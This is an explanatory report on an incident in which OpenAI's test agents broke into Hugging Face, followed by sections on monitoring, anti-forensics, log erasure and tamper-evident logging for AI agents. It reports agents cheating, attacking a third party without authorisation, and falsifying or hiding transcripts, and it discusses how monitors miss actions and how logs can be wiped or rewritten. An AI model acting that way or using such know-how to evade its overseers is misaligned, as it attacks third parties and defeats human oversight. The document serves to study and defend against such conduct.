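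*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* investigation from 29 September, which reports that two employees had written to executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw these messages, but only employees who spoke anonymously said that no further precautions followed. If the account is right, the lack of monitoring was deliberate, and better alerts alone would not have fixed it.

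There is still no explanation of why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigators could not supply it, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call those limits "terrifying". The word is strong, but the complaint is fair, because the agents' thinking is available in great detail while the most important decision of 27 June is covered in one sentence.

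### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. This claim covers several systems, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

OpenAI's products include filters that look for dangerous hacking. In OpenAI's tests, these filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym consists of hacking, so the tests reveal little about whether the filters could distinguish an attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company, which is what the staff needed to know. Anthropic's filters had the same weakness.

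A second system, called auto-review, is more relevant to detection. When an agent's action needs special permissions, another model checks it before it runs. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript that OpenAI tried. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tried, or how often auto-review flags harmless actions. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the rate at which agents attacked other systems to under 1% of the rate in the test setup. This is encouraging, but it concerns preventing misbehaviour rather than detecting it.

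Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It bases this claim, its boldest, on running monitors over the records afterwards.

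The monitors would probably have found something, because the agents wrote openly about cheating, attacking a third party without authorisation and tampering with their transcripts. Detecting that would not have required a subtle monitor. But OpenAI was testing on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it had used what it learned to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the version it credits with the early warning includes those improvements, the result is a poor guide to how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the claim.

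OpenAI also already had more than a day's warning. The port-sweep alert reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they understood much of what it meant. An earlier alert would have protected Hugging Face only if someone had stopped the agents because of it. OpenAI's new rules address this by requiring responders to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule would cover a run like that only if the alert were graded among the most serious.

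EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools, which would include tests like ExploitGym.

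## Why intrusions leave traces and what anti-forensics can remove

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left enough evidence for investigators to recover about 17,600 actions. This fits what forensic scientists have long held, that people can hardly do anything at a scene without leaving evidence. Security specialists similarly argue that an intruder on a network has to avoid every sensor, because a defender needs a signal from only one. Both arguments rest on premises that hold for only some machines. Even on those machines, an intruder may be able to remove some of the evidence afterwards.

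### Locard's principle on a computer

The French forensic scientist Edmond Locard (1877–1966) held that a criminal brings something to the scene of a crime and leaves with something from it. This is Locard's exchange principle, better known as "every contact leaves a trace". A burglar who breaks a window may leave fibres on the frame and carry away splinters of glass. Paul Kirk, a later forensic scientist, thought such evidence more trustworthy than human witnesses, who can forget or lie.

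Fibres rub off on a window frame whether or not anybody wants a record, but a computer records an event only because someone wrote software to do so, usually with no thought of crime. An operating system records when a file last changed, which helps backup programs select what to copy. Some file systems keep a list of recent changes so that they can recover from a crash. One command can therefore leave entries in several places that the person who typed it has never heard of.

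The July break-in left traces on both sides, much like the two-way exchange Locard described. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an internal OpenAI server, and OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files its agents had stored.

But "every contact leaves a trace" is less reliable for computers than for burglaries. It is a good working assumption for an investigator, but it is false as a general law about computers. If nobody wrote software to record a certain kind of event, or an administrator switched the recording off to save space, the event may leave no trace. New entries often overwrite old ones, so a trace may last only hours. Theft is also harder to notice, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. And Kirk's point about lying doesn't apply to digital records, because anyone with enough access can rewrite them.

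### One signal out of many

Security specialists often talk about the defender's dilemma, in which the defender has to protect every weak point but an intruder needs to find only one. The blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes a corresponding "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start a response. Bejtlich thought this was true even on a single machine, and that discovery became more likely as the intruder spread to others.

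Another practitioner's post, Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, goes further and rejects the older dilemma as a misunderstanding of how attacks work. After getting in, an intruder usually still has to look around, gain further access and take something, and each step gives the defender another chance.

Bejtlich added that detecting an intruder depends on how much of the network the security team can observe. The team often can't decide this because it does not own the computers. The intruder's dilemma therefore applies only where there are sensors.

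Even then, the intruder's actions have to look wrong for anyone to notice. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, attributes 67% of its 661 cases to a root cause of compromised identity, such as a stolen or guessed password. An intruder who logs in as an employee creates plenty of records, but they look like the employee's.

Someone also has to act on the signal. OpenAI's staff understood much of the alert they received on 27 June but let the run continue.

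*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on TaoSecurity, the blog that also published Bejtlich's post, argues that intruders generally can't hide perfectly and forever. It says they are harder to detect if they stay briefly and take little, but that both are good for the defence. This is less reassuring with AI agents, which can do a lot in a short stay, as they did at Hugging Face.

### How the odds add up

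A simple formula shows why long intrusions should be easier to detect. Suppose that each action has the same chance *p* of raising an alert, and that the actions are independent, so that what happens on one does not affect the chance on the next. The chance that a single action raises no alert is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* actions in a row raise none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one alert is therefore:

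1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to an intrusion of 17,600 actions, the number recovered at Hugging Face, and to an intrusion of 100 actions. The values of *p* are invented.

| Chance of an alert per action | 100 actions | 17,600 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |

If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert reaches 50% after about 6,900 actions. A monitor that rarely detects any single action can therefore still be quite good at detecting a long intrusion, though it will probably miss a short one.

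In practice the actions are not independent, most obviously because some devices send no telemetry. On such a device *p* is zero however long the intruder works there. Suppose half of all intrusions take place on these devices and the other half on machines where the chance of an alert is 1 in 5,000 per action. The average is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of at least one alert in 17,600 actions falls from 83% to about 49%, because half the intrusions can never raise one. For 100 actions it stays at about 1%. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of detection most for long intrusions.

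Repetition causes a similar problem. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, guidance from a working group on digital evidence, distinguishes random errors, which have a measurable rate, from systematic errors, which occur whenever a particular, usually unknown condition is met. It describes digital forensics as far more prone to systematic errors. The guidance is about forensic tools, but a monitor is also software, so if its rules miss an action once, they will probably miss it each time it is repeated.

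In the UK AI Security Institute's test, none of the agents' 19 out-of-scope actions set off an alert, but the use of Tor did. The value of *p* was close to zero for most of what the agents were doing and high for Tor connections. Either number would be hard to guess from an average.

### What counts as anti-forensics

The discussion so far assumes that traces stay in place. Anti-forensics means efforts to reduce the amount or quality of evidence available to an investigator. Researchers have never quite agreed on a definition, but two from 2006, by Rogers and by Harris, remain common starting points, and Okoye, Karim and colleagues (2026) still cite both. Garfinkel surveyed the available tools in 2007. In *Anti-forensics*, Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016) collected 308 programs and used them to extend Rogers's categories.

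| Work | What anti-forensics is | How it is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers (2006) | Attempts to harm the existence, amount or quality of evidence from a crime scene, or to make it hard or impossible to examine | Hiding data; wiping traces; obscuring the trail; attacking forensic tools and processes |
| Harris (2006) | Any attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to the forensic process | Destroying evidence; hiding it; eliminating its sources; counterfeiting it |
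| Garfinkel (2007) | An expanding range of software and methods that get in the way of forensic work and the people doing it | A survey of tools, including attacks on forensic software |
| Conlan and colleagues (2016) | Any interference with a scientifically valid forensic investigation | Rogers's four categories in finer detail, plus "possible indications" of anti-forensic activity |

Harris was trying to fix earlier definitions of anti-forensics. According to *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 papers on the subject, one left out the analysis of evidence and another ignored the forensic process. Harris's definition covers a log that survives intact but that nobody can read. Rogers's does too, but it ties the evidence to a crime scene. Harris's is easier to apply to AI agents, because an agent that misbehaves in a test may not have committed a crime, and the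 investigator is more likely to be an engineer than a police officer.

The main disagreement is over whether anti-forensics requires intent. Conlan and colleagues include software that nobody designed for anti-forensics, such as the encryption built into ordinary devices. Schneider and colleagues use this definition to select papers but argue that intent should decide what counts. In their view, a hacker who runs a tool to delete logs is practising anti-forensics, but a cloud provider that deletes old data to save money is only making investigation harder. By this test, OpenAI did not practise anti-forensics when it rebuilt its server in July, although the rebuild wiped the agents' message board.

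An AI agent's intent is often the least certain part of an incident, even though intent is a sensible test for a court. An agent might delete files to conceal something, or because it considers tidying up part of the job. The UK agent that hid evidence of its actions may have believed it was playing a game. It is therefore more practical to establish first what happened to the evidence, and to treat the reason as a separate question.

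### Four things that can happen to evidence

Peron and Legary proposed a simpler division in 2005, in which an adversary can destroy evidence, hide it, manipulate it or prevent its creation. An investigator faces a quite different situation in each case.

Destroying a record may leave a gap or signs of the deletion, and it achieves little if another copy exists. Hidden evidence still exists, so an investigator may recover it, as Hugging Face did when it deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted.

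Falsified evidence is more dangerous, because a reader may not realise that anything is wrong. Researchers also study it most, in 42 of the 123 papers. Schneider and colleagues describe a series of controlled experiments in which students and professionals tried to falsify records of web browsing and the contents of a computer's memory. This proved difficult to do unnoticed, because every change created inconsistencies with other data, which then had to be changed too.

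This is encouraging for defenders, but the participants were human and failed partly because the task took so much work. An AI agent can work for much longer without tiring, so those experiments can't show how well one would do. Schneider and colleagues found no research on anti-forensics involving AI systems in the literature up to July 2024.

An investigator cannot recover evidence that was never created. Conlan and colleagues call preventing its creation "data contraception", and only one of their 308 programs fell into this category. But evidence is often missing without any effort by the intruder, because the organisation never turned on the relevant logging.

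Attacks on forensic tools and processes, one of Rogers's categories, target the investigation itself, so they don't fit neatly into this division. Conlan and colleagues found only four programs of this kind but thought such attacks could do the most damage. These attacks matter more now that AI models read the evidence, as they did for both Hugging Face and METR. Schneider and colleagues warn that investigators greatly underestimate the risk from inputs designed to mislead machine-learning systems. Only three of the papers they reviewed dealt with it.

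Counts of anti-forensic programs are a poor guide to what intruders do. Conlan and colleagues collected 308 programs, of which 153 hide data, 113 wipe it, 38 obscure a trail and four attack forensic tools. But 127 of the 308 are encryption programs and 33 are for sharing files directly between users. Schneider and colleagues no longer regard ordinary encryption as anti-forensic, and removing both groups would cut the list by about half. Conlan and colleagues also found the programs through web searches for terms such as "best" and "most popular", which favours programs the public can easily download.

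Research on anti-forensics is similarly lopsided. About half of the papers reviewed by Schneider and colleagues deal with data storage, mostly on the disks of ordinary computers. Only three cover cloud systems and four cover networks, where AI agents do much of their work. Researchers who study malicious software usually use "anti-forensics" to mean software that avoids detection for as long as possible, which Schneider and colleagues would rather call "anti-incident response". An intruder can avoid detection without removing the evidence, for instance by triggering no alerts but leaving a complete log.

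### How well erasure works

The first careful tests found that erasing evidence was harder than sellers of erasure software suggested. Geiger (2005) examined six commercial programs designed to permanently remove files and records of computer activity, and found that all six had shortcomings that could let an investigator recover significant evidence. Each also left a distinct "operational fingerprint" from which an analyst could identify the program and so know where to look for leftover data.

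Garfinkel and Malan reached a similar conclusion about a common but largely untested method of overwriting deleted files. It worked on three of the file systems they tried and failed on three others, and in one case they recovered 248 files in full.

The software has since improved. *Digital Tool Marks (DTMs)*, a 2019 test of eight free wiping programs, argues that investigators can no longer count on recovering a file's contents if someone has used such a program properly. Mistakes can still leave files recoverable, as with one popular program that did only an ordinary deletion unless the user changed a setting. Even when the contents were gone, the programs left traces of their use in the file system's records, in several cases including the time of the wiping.

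Between 2005 and 2019, erased data became much harder to recover, but investigators could often still tell that something had been erased. An organisation might therefore learn that an agent had removed files without ever finding out what was in them.

These results are limited because the 2019 test used only six sample files on two types of file system, mostly with the programs' standard settings, and was meant to show what a person with little technical knowledge would leave behind. A skilled intruder might leave less. Schneider and colleagues also cite work by Lowetz and colleagues on cloud machines, where attempts to hide a user's activity could be highly effective against an investigator who had a copy of the machine. Cloud machines are closer than home computers to the conditions in which AI agents work. But a copy of one machine does not include records kept elsewhere, and an investigator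 with access to the cloud provider's logs might do better.

There is also little empirical evidence on how widely people use anti-forensics, according to *When finding nothing may be evidence of something*, a 2019 article on the marks that anti-forensic tools leave. Laboratory tests can measure how well a method works but not how often people use it.

### Why logs go missing

Incident-response firms have better figures on one part of the problem, because they record when the logs they need are missing. Sophos has published such figures for several years. Logs were missing in nearly 42% of the cases covered by Sophos (2023), from January 2022 to June 2023. Intruders had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those cases, or about a third of all cases. The sample was 232 cases, according to the trade publication CXO Insight ME.

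A year later, Sophos' *It takes two* (2025), which covers 413 cases from 2024, found logs missing in 47%. The most common reason, at 20%, was that the logs were unavailable. Intruders had cleared them in 17%, and in 7% the organisation had not kept them long enough. These figures add up to nearly 47%, so they are probably shares of all cases, not only those with missing logs. If so, the share in which intruders cleared logs had roughly halved.

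At least part of that fall may come from a change in the sample rather than from intruders losing interest in deleting logs. The earlier sample contained only organisations that had called Sophos in for help, while the 2024 sample also included customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Logs were missing in 39% of the monitored customers' cases, against 66% of the others.

In the following year's data, missing logs were the second most common finding in Sophos's miscellaneous category, behind the lack of multi-factor login (59% of cases) and ahead of unprotected machines (29%). Unavailability was still the leading cause of missing logs, but retention problems had doubled, largely because of firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. An agent might easily still be running after the firewall has deleted its record of how the run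 began.

These gaps limited what investigators could establish. In 42% of the 661 cases, they could tell that the attacker had used compromised credentials but not how the attacker had obtained them, often because telemetry was missing. In 84% of the cases classed as data theft, they could not identify who was responsible. These figures cover only intrusions that someone had already detected.

Sophos sells monitoring and has an interest in these findings, especially the comparison that favours its own customers. Its cases are also not a random sample. About 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and intrusions that left no sign would not be included. Still, the basic finding that intruders delete logs but organisations also lose many for other reasons is plausible, and it agrees with Mandiant's account of intrusions that lasted longer than the victims kept their logs.

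### When concealment becomes evidence

Removing evidence can itself leave traces. Windows, for example, creates a new entry when someone clears its main event logs, and Sophos advises organisations to watch for that entry. Wiping programs also leave traces. A falsified record may contradict another that the intruder did not know about or could not reach. If the organisation sends copies of its logs to another machine, comparing them with the originals reveals missing entries, and cryptographic methods can expose some alterations even without a full second copy.

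Concealment can also attract attention before anyone has found the original misbehaviour, as the agents' use of Tor did in the UK test.

How much a gap in a log proves depends on how often gaps occur for other reasons. An empty hour deserves an investigation on a server that hasn't lost an entry in five years, but means little on a machine that drops entries every week. The Sophos figures for 2024 imply that intruders had cleared the logs in about a third of the cases where logs were missing, and all of those cases had called for an investigation. The share would presumably be much smaller among ordinary machines, where most gaps have nothing to do with an intruder.

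Gaps in an AI agent's records can also have innocent causes. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion were missing activity because the agents' sandboxes had been reset, while others contained entries that agents had falsified. An investigator who assumed that either tampering or technical faults explained every problem would have misread some of the transcripts.

The presence of an anti-forensic tool is even weaker evidence. Conlan and colleagues list it among their "possible indications", alongside examples such as an encrypted virtual machine, which can hide a lot but also has many innocent uses. Investigators may also fail to recognise the tool. When Conlan and colleagues compared 2,780 files from anti-forensic programs with NIST's reference library of known software, only 423 matched.

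The opposite mistake is to treat an empty search as proof that nothing happened. The Forensic Focus column *It's not always what you find…* advises forensic examiners to name the searches they ran and report that those searches found nothing, because missing information does not prove that an event did not occur. METR worded its August statement about its own evaluations this way. It reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of hacking, which is a narrower claim than saying that no agent had hacked anyone.

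Activity that was never logged is the hardest to detect, because it leaves no gap in the records. If logging was never switched on, a search of the machine will look the same whether an agent did nothing there or a great deal. An investigator then has to look elsewhere, in the victim's logs or those of a network device that the traffic passed through.

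## Logs that reveal tampering

Even if a log has no gaps, somebody may have rewritten it. A log has integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered its entries since the system wrote them. An ordinary log offers no way to check this, because anyone who controls the machine can edit it like any other file. Hugging Face faced this problem in July with the logs it retrieved from the agents' sandbox. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have developed logs for which a few bytes kept elsewhere can provide much of the evidence of tampering that a full second copy would.

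### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept only a file's hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

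If a system hashed each log entry separately, an intruder could delete an entry along with its hash, and the rest would still match. A hash chain closes this gap by including the previous hash in each new one. If *m*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the hash stored with that entry is:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the system starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

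In this example, the payroll system that the invoice-matching agent got into recorded three events. Someone later changes the second entry from "salary record opened" to "holiday calendar opened". The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 login, shared account | 7c1e | 7c1e |
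| 2 | 02:11 salary record opened | a94b | 3d60 |
| 3 | 02:15 logout | 52f8 | e07a |

A checker starts at the top of the log. Entry 1 matches. For entry 2, the checker hashes 7c1e together with the new text and gets 3d60, but the log has a94b, so something has changed. The intruder could replace a94b with 3d60 to make entry 2 pass, but entry 3 would then fail because the system calculated its hash from a94b.

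A plain chain is weak because the intruder can recompute every remaining hash. The hash function is public, and a modern computer can recompute a million hashes in seconds. The rewritten chain is then consistent, and only a copy of the original last hash, kept somewhere the intruder could not reach, would reveal the tampering. If someone had written down 52f8 before the break-in, it would not match the new last hash, e07a.

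*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of this kind for AI agents' tool requests. Its checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first break and whether an entry is missing or altered. But if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, the program can detect this only by comparing the log with an outside copy of the latest hash, which the system supplies for that purpose.

### Keys that the machine destroys

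Secret keys can also protect a chain. A message authentication code is a short tag calculated from a message and a key, and nobody can produce a valid tag without the key. But a machine that tags its own log has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine can tag a false history.

Forward integrity is the property that entries written before a break-in stay protected even after the intruder has everything on the machine. Bellare and Yee (2001), in work that dates back to 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, achieved it with keys that change as the log grows. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier paper by Schneier and Kelsey, sets out the steps. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere first share a secret key, *A*₀. For each entry *j*, the logging machine then does the following:

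1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, which gives the chain value *Y*ⱼ.
2. It calculates a tag for *Y*ⱼ with the current key, *A*ⱼ, and stores the tag in the log.
3. It hashes *A*ⱼ to get the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁, and permanently overwrites *A*ⱼ.

Hashing works in only one direction, so anyone who holds *A*ⱼ can calculate every later key but none of the earlier ones. The trusted machine kept *A*₀, so it can calculate every key and check every tag.

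Suppose an intruder takes control while the machine is writing entry 1,001, before it has replaced the key. The machine's memory holds *A*₁₀₀₁ but none of the keys for the first 1,000 entries. The intruder cannot read those entries, because each encryption key was derived from a tagging key that the machine has destroyed. The intruder also cannot change, reorder or add to them without the trusted machine finding out. The intruder can delete them, but cannot write convincing replacements.

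Entry 1,001 has no such protection, because the intruder holds its key. From entry 1,002 onwards, the intruder decides what the log contains. If the intruder had taken over a moment later, after the machine had replaced the key, entry 1,001 would have been safe too.

The log entries just before a takeover are often the most valuable, since they may record how the intruder got in. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that many logging systems queue entries before processing them, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough may reach the queue before the entries are processed. Their system, Nitro, tags each entry immediately, inside the core of the operating system. They assume that after an attack appears in the log, there is enough time for a fast tag before the attacker gains full control, but not enough to send entries elsewhere.

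How much forward integrity would help with AI agents depends on whether they take over the machine that keeps the log. None of the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test attacked the institute's systems, so it would have protected every log entry. At OpenAI, agents had administrator rights over the Artifactory server for nine days before anyone noticed. Forward integrity would have protected that server's log entries up to 26 June, but perhaps few of the later ones.

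### Tree-based logs

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to a chain, the log's operator has to supply every later link up to a hash that the reader already trusts. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, that means about 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach reduced this to about three kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a tree (*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2009).

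To build a Merkle tree from four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the system first hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and finally hashes those two results together. The last hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To prove that *c* is there, the operator supplies the hash of *d* and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The reader hashes *c*, combines the result with the hash of *d*, combines that with the hash for *a* and *b*, and checks that the final hash matches the root. A log of four entries requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

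A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log begins with the same entries as an earlier one. Suppose the log has grown from four entries to eight. The old root now covers the left half of the new tree, so the operator supplies one hash covering the four new entries. The reader combines this hash with the old root, and the result should match the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, it would not match.

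Other sizes take a few more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the maximum number of hashes for *n* entries as log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 for 1,048,576 entries.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The owner of a website can search the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested. The logs do not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and the owner has to decide what to do about any they find.

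Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks into it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. The second assumption better fits the situation of an outsider who wants to check an AI company's account of its own agents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' communications, notes that readers still have to trust the operator if the operator alone controls an append-only log.

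Crosby and Wallach's answer is to check the log constantly. Whoever submits an entry receives a signed root and passes it to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors then demand proofs that the entry is present and that successive roots are consistent. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can alter the entries behind it without being caught.

The auditors can check a random sample of roots, and an operator who tampers more is more likely to be caught. If they check each root independently with a 5% probability, an operator who has tampered with the entries behind one root has a 95% chance of escaping notice, but one who has tampered with the entries behind 100 roots has about a 0.6% chance.

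Organisations also delete old records for legitimate reasons, and a log that flagged every deletion as an attack would be hard to use. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the operator can remove old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was removed. *aiAuthZ* keeps every entry but erases its detailed contents after a set period. Investigators can still verify what the system decided about each of the agent's requests, but they can't recover the details, which they may need.

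### Missing endings and double versions

Truncation means cutting entries off the end of a log. A chain is weak here because each entry is protected by the one after it, and the last entry has none after it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this with a tamper-evident log they built for AI agents. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed the change at every position except the last.

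Schneier and Kelsey's remedy is for the machine to write a closing entry and then destroy its final key. An intruder who later shortens the log can't produce a valid closing entry at an earlier point, so the missing entry reveals the tampering. This works only if the machine has properly closed the log, and an attack may prevent that.

Zhao and colleagues found that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, was vulnerable to truncation because it stored its tags unencrypted beside the entries. QuickLog2 kept only one combined tag for the whole log, so an investigator could tell that the log had been changed but not which entries were still good. Nitro also keeps a combined tag but occasionally saves an encrypted copy. An auditor can use the saved copies to find a stretch of the log that is still intact, and an intruder can't reuse them to make a shortened log look complete.

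Even a complete log can mislead people if its operator shows different versions to different readers. Each version has its own valid hashes and proofs, so no reader can detect the deception alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could evade Certificate Transparency's audits this way. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms are available.

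One such mechanism is a witness, an outside party that signs a log's roots. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding witnesses to a public directory of encryption keys. Each witness stores the latest root it has signed for a log, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. This takes few resources because the witness doesn't need to store the log itself. Adding witnesses delayed new entries by less than a second.

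Valsorda's software accepts a root once two of three chosen witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs share at least one witness, and an honest witness would refuse to sign two conflicting versions. However, Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the three witnesses. A reader worried about Geomys would do better to require signatures from the other two.

If a log needs signatures from only three of ten witnesses, two versions could each collect three signatures from separate groups. Valsorda therefore advises showing at least eight witnesses' signatures to the people who monitor such a log. Since eight and three add up to more than ten, at least one witness must have signed both the monitors' version and any version shown to someone else.

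An operator could also hide recent entries by showing monitors an outdated root. The first version of Valsorda's software did not check for this. The fix was to look at the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures.

Witnesses are still fairly few. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated witness devices held by custodians around the world. All 15 depend on the reputation of a single team, TrustFabric, and the post argues that more independent organisations would make the network stronger. It also notes that witnesses do not evaluate a log's contents, so a witness will sign the root of a log full of nonsense as long as nobody has altered the earlier entries.

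Witnesses don't preserve the log either. If an intruder destroys the only copy, the signed roots prove that a log existed, but nobody can recover its contents. Keeping a copy on another machine prevents this loss. Schneier and Kelsey thought that a machine with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one should send each entry there as it was written. They intended their method for machines without such a connection.

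Most AI agents that work in a company's data centre have a connection to a separate system, so the obvious first step is to copy their logs there. Hash chains and trees are most useful when that connection may fail, or when readers have reason to doubt whoever keeps the copy.

### Write-once storage and trusted hardware

Schneier and Kelsey wrote that cryptography can't stop an intruder from deleting a log. To prevent deletion, they recommended a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mentioned that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

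Modern versions of this idea try to make a log tamper-proof, and each relies on different assumptions.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Printout or write-once disc | Entries reach it before the intruder interferes, and nobody removes or replaces it |
| Cloud storage locked against changes | The provider enforces the lock, and no administrator can lift it early |
| External logging device, such as HardLog or OmniLog | The machine sends each event as it happens, and the device cannot rewrite what it has stored |
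| Protected memory, as in NoDrop | The machine has a suitable Intel processor, and the processor keeps the log's memory separate |
| Trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove which program it is running | Its signing keys stay secret, nothing leaks from it, and the program is sound |

These assumptions are mostly about physical objects and the companies that make or keep them. Crosby and Wallach preferred cryptographic proofs partly because a hardware scheme has to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. An AI agent usually lacks that access, so hardware is more attractive against an agent than against a dishonest employee. But an agent with an administrator's password might be able to change a setting that only software enforces.

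Zhao and colleagues explain that hardware protection can also be slow, because the machine may have to wait for the log to be safe before it continues. They say these systems are impractical for many cloud computers because they need special equipment. Write-once storage also preserves mistakes, including any personal data that should not have been logged.

### What tamper-evident logs cost

Hashing takes little computation, but a busy computer can produce log entries faster than a poorly designed system can protect them. Zhao and colleagues measured this with seven demanding workloads, including a simulated mail server, on machines with 36 processor cores. QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%.

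Most of the difference came from design rather than from the cryptography. eAudit, a fast logger with no tamper protection, lost at most 4.9%. Adding Nitro's cryptographic method to eAudit without redesigning it raised the losses to between 10% and 52%. Nitro avoids this partly by having each processor core tag its own entries and by making the entries smaller. In the mail-server test, its entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

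The workloads were meant to push the systems to their limits, so losses on an ordinary machine should be much lower. But AI agents can create extreme conditions themselves, as they did in July when they overloaded Artifactory. An overloaded logger might lose evidence when investigators most need it, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

A log of an agent's tool calls has far fewer entries than a log of everything the operating system does. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that stores what the agent proposed to do, which rules or people approved it, what ran and what changed. It links these entries in a chain, groups them into trees of 100, and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. The researchers turned on these protections one at a time and compared the results.

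| Protection | Typical time per entry | Storage per entry | Edits and deletions exposed | Conflicting versions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain log) | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Chain and trees | 48.8 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and published roots | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

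The small differences between the last three times are noise. At these rates, a log of 17,600 actions, the number Hugging Face recovered, would take up about nine megabytes. Recording it would take roughly six seconds of processing, which is negligible for an intrusion that lasted days, and most of that time would go to preparing the roots for publication.

The price of publication depends heavily on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent takes one action a second, groups of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of activity without a published root. Groups of ten would reduce that to ten seconds but cost about ten times as much.

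Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, which means many organisations would not need a blockchain. Publication is more useful when two organisations disagree about what an agent did and have not already chosen a record-keeper they both trust.

The perfect scores in the table come from tests in which the researchers used a program to tamper with mostly artificial logs. They replayed only five real agent runs, totaling 38 actions, and used those to measure speed. The scores also assume that suitable evidence survives. For example, exposing truncation after a break-in still requires a copy on another machine. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how well it would resist a capable agent trying to defeat it.

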